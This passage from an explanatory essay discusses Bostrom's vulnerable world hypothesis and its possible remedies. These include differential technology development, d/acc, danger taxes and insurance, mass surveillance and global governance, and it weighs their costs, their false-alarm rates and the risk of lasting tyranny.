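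The principle requires people to judge in advance which technologies are dangerous. This is easy in some cases, and Bostrom would discourage work on biological weapons and encourage better monitoring of outbreaks and of secret weapons programmes. Many other technologies are hard to judge. The same AI model, for example, can help design a vaccine or a weapon. Bostrom also accepts that inventing technologies in a better order is not enough if destruction remains easier than protection however far technology advances.

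Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a similar approach, called "d/acc", in 2023. The "d" stands for defence, decentralization and democracy, and "acc" stands for acceleration. Buterin wants rapid progress in technologies that protect people without putting one authority in charge. For example, a building's owner can install air filters without watching the occupants.

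Nielsen thinks the two ideas overlap a great deal and that neither explains how to make protection profitable. Safety is often a public good, which people benefit from whether or not they paid for it, so markets supply too little. Suppose a filter costs a shop $1,000, saves its owner $600 in sick days and saves everybody else $5,000. Society would gain from the filter, but the owner would lose $400. Stockpiles have the same problem, and Esvelt thinks governments may be the only buyers that can afford enough respirators.

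Economists usually propose subsidizing activities that help others and taxing those that harm them. Nielsen suggests that an AI "danger tax" might work somewhat like a carbon tax. But governments can measure carbon emissions, whereas they can only guess at the harm from a possible attack, and the same AI model may also do a lot of good. The compulsory insurance that Esvelt proposes would give private insurers a reason to estimate the risk. It would work less well for the worst disasters, because no insurer could pay for the deaths of millions of people.

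### Bostrom's four remedies

Bostrom calls a world vulnerable if some future technology would almost certainly devastate it by default. He considers four ways to protect such a world: restricting technology, changing people's motives, preventing attacks through extremely effective policing, and creating effective global governance.

Bostrom sees little promise in restricting technology as a general remedy. Stopping every dangerous invention would mean stopping nearly all invention everywhere, which is unrealistic, and he counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe in its own right. Narrower restrictions can still help, but they protect only against dangers that somebody has foreseen.

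Changing motives would not be enough either, because a few remaining attackers could still devastate civilization. Bostrom thinks only a radical re-engineering of human nature could change motives enough to remove the danger. He makes an exception for the first few years of a technology, when perhaps only specialists in certain laboratories can use it and employers can screen them. Motives also matter more when the actors are states, because a handful of governments is easier to influence than eight billion people. This fits Kemp's conclusion that the spread of nuclear weapons depends mainly on whether states want them.

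The remaining options are policing and global governance. Bostrom illustrates policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears around their neck a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI examines the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. He estimates that the system would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world GDP, and might pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime.

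Policing inside one country is not enough if an attack from another could kill billions. Every state would have to prevent such attacks, including states that value privacy too highly to adopt mass surveillance. An effective global authority could make them comply. It could also order states to give up their nuclear weapons, and could inspect those states as closely as necessary. Bostrom notes that a single dominant superpower could play this role instead of a world parliament.

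The record of arms control supports part of his argument. Inspectors discovered what North Korea and Syria were doing, but other governments could not agree on an adequate response. A stronger authority might have acted. Both Cold War superpowers achieved only limited disarmament, even though they accepted that nuclear war could destroy them.

Bostrom worries that governments would start building a surveillance system too late, since the work would take years and a dangerous discovery might spread within days. He therefore considers building the system in advance and keeping it mostly switched off until an emergency.

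### The case against surveillance and world government

A surveillance system powerful enough to stop every secret attack could also stop every secret opposition meeting. Bostrom acknowledges that it could help despots prevent rebellions, and that people who knew they were always being recorded might stop expressing unpopular opinions. The danger would remain even if the system were kept switched off, because a later government could turn it on.

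World government could make a tyranny permanent. Bad governments have often fallen because they lost wars, ran out of money or looked worse than their neighbours, and a world government would have no neighbours to defeat it or be compared with it. Bostrom concedes that if one ideology or interest group captured a world government, the rulers might never allow anybody to try an alternative.

Mass surveillance would also produce many false alarms. Suppose 8,000 of the world's eight billion people are planning mass murder, and the system correctly flags 99 percent of them but also flags one innocent person in 1,000. It would flag about 7,900 plotters and eight million innocent people, or roughly 1,000 innocent people for every plotter. Bostrom thinks that after the destruction of several cities, the public might accept locking up 100 innocent people for every plotter. Even that ratio would require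 a false alarm rate ten times lower.

The system would still have missed 80 plotters. If one attack were enough to devastate civilization and all 8,000 tried, the system would need to be 99.999 percent reliable against each of them to have a 90 percent chance of stopping them all. It would also have to watch its own staff. Bruce Ivins, who may have sent the anthrax letters, was a trusted employee of a biodefence laboratory.

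Stronger states may also fight worse wars. Bostrom points out that the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were good at taxing and conscripting their people, so better surveillance without better global governance could increase the danger of such wars. Robin Hanson argues in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that governments respond especially badly to extreme scenarios, as they did to early fears about nanotechnology.

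Bostrom has two replies. The first is "structured transparency", a design in which several independent bodies must consent before anyone can use the system, and officials see only the information they need. The second is that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a much worse one built in a panic. This is plausible, but the careful system could also make it easier for a panicking government to build the worse one, because the cameras would already be in place.

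Nielsen asks whether surveillance could detect catastrophic threats while leaving people at least as free as they are now. He calls this "provably beneficial surveillance". By "provable" he means very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs where possible and practical safeguards elsewhere. He argues that most existing systems have had little outside oversight, so designers have hardly explored how to prevent abuse. He also notes that Apple knows far more about him than the East German secret police knew about most citizens, yet companies like Apple seem to have done much less harm.

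The comparison with Apple is only mildly encouraging, because Apple cannot imprison anyone and its customers can leave. Nielsen does not propose Apple as a model, and he has no finished design of his own. Mathematics could perhaps guarantee that a program reveals only certain information, but it could not stop a government from replacing the program or changing the definition of a catastrophic threat. Nielsen thinks people should be extremely hesitant to accept a system like the Panopticon, and he suspects there are other solutions.

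### How great would the danger have to be?

Cheap defences are worth buying even when the danger is small. If a pandemic would cost the United States $10 trillion and early warning would prevent a tenth of that loss, monitoring at $1 billion a year pays for itself when the chance of a pandemic is above 0.1 percent a year. The world has had five respiratory pandemics since 1918, or about one every 20 years, so early warning is worth buying even if nobody ever attacks.

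The case for stockpiling respirators is less clear-cut. If a stockpile costs $100 billion, lasts ten years and would save $10 trillion in a pandemic deadly enough to keep essential workers at home, it is worth buying only if the chance of such a pandemic exceeds 0.1 percent a year. None of the last five pandemics was that deadly, so the case depends partly on how likely a deliberate attack is, but an annual risk of 0.1 percent is not an extreme assumption.

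Universal surveillance under a global authority would need far stronger evidence to justify it, because it could itself cause a catastrophe in the form of lasting tyranny. Assuming it would prevent 80 percent of the attacks that would otherwise devastate civilization, the table shows how likely such an attack would have to be for the benefit to outweigh the added risk of tyranny over the same period.

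| Added chance of lasting tyranny | If tyranny is as bad as devastation | If tyranny is four times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.25% | 5% |
| 5% | 6.25% | 25% |
| 20% | 25% | 100% |

The right-hand column may be more realistic. Bostrom's definition of devastation includes disasters that 85 percent of people survive. The survivors might recover within a few generations, while a permanent tyranny by definition would not end. The table leaves out both the everyday loss of privacy and benefits such as less crime and fewer wars.

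Surveillance should also be judged only against the danger that would remain after cheaper measures. If the chance of devastation is 10 percent, and clean air, respirators and DNA screening would remove three quarters of it, surveillance could reduce only the remaining 2.5 percent. It would be most valuable against a weapon with common ingredients and no effective defence. Bostrom's "easy nukes" are an imaginary example, and no real one is known.

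Bostrom suggests starting with partial measures, such as background checks in certain laboratories, better tracking of materials and equipment, and protection for whistleblowers. He warns that these measures cover only some dangers and may not last. But a government can drop a background check that proves useless, whereas people might be unable to undo a permanent world government if it proved to be a mistake.
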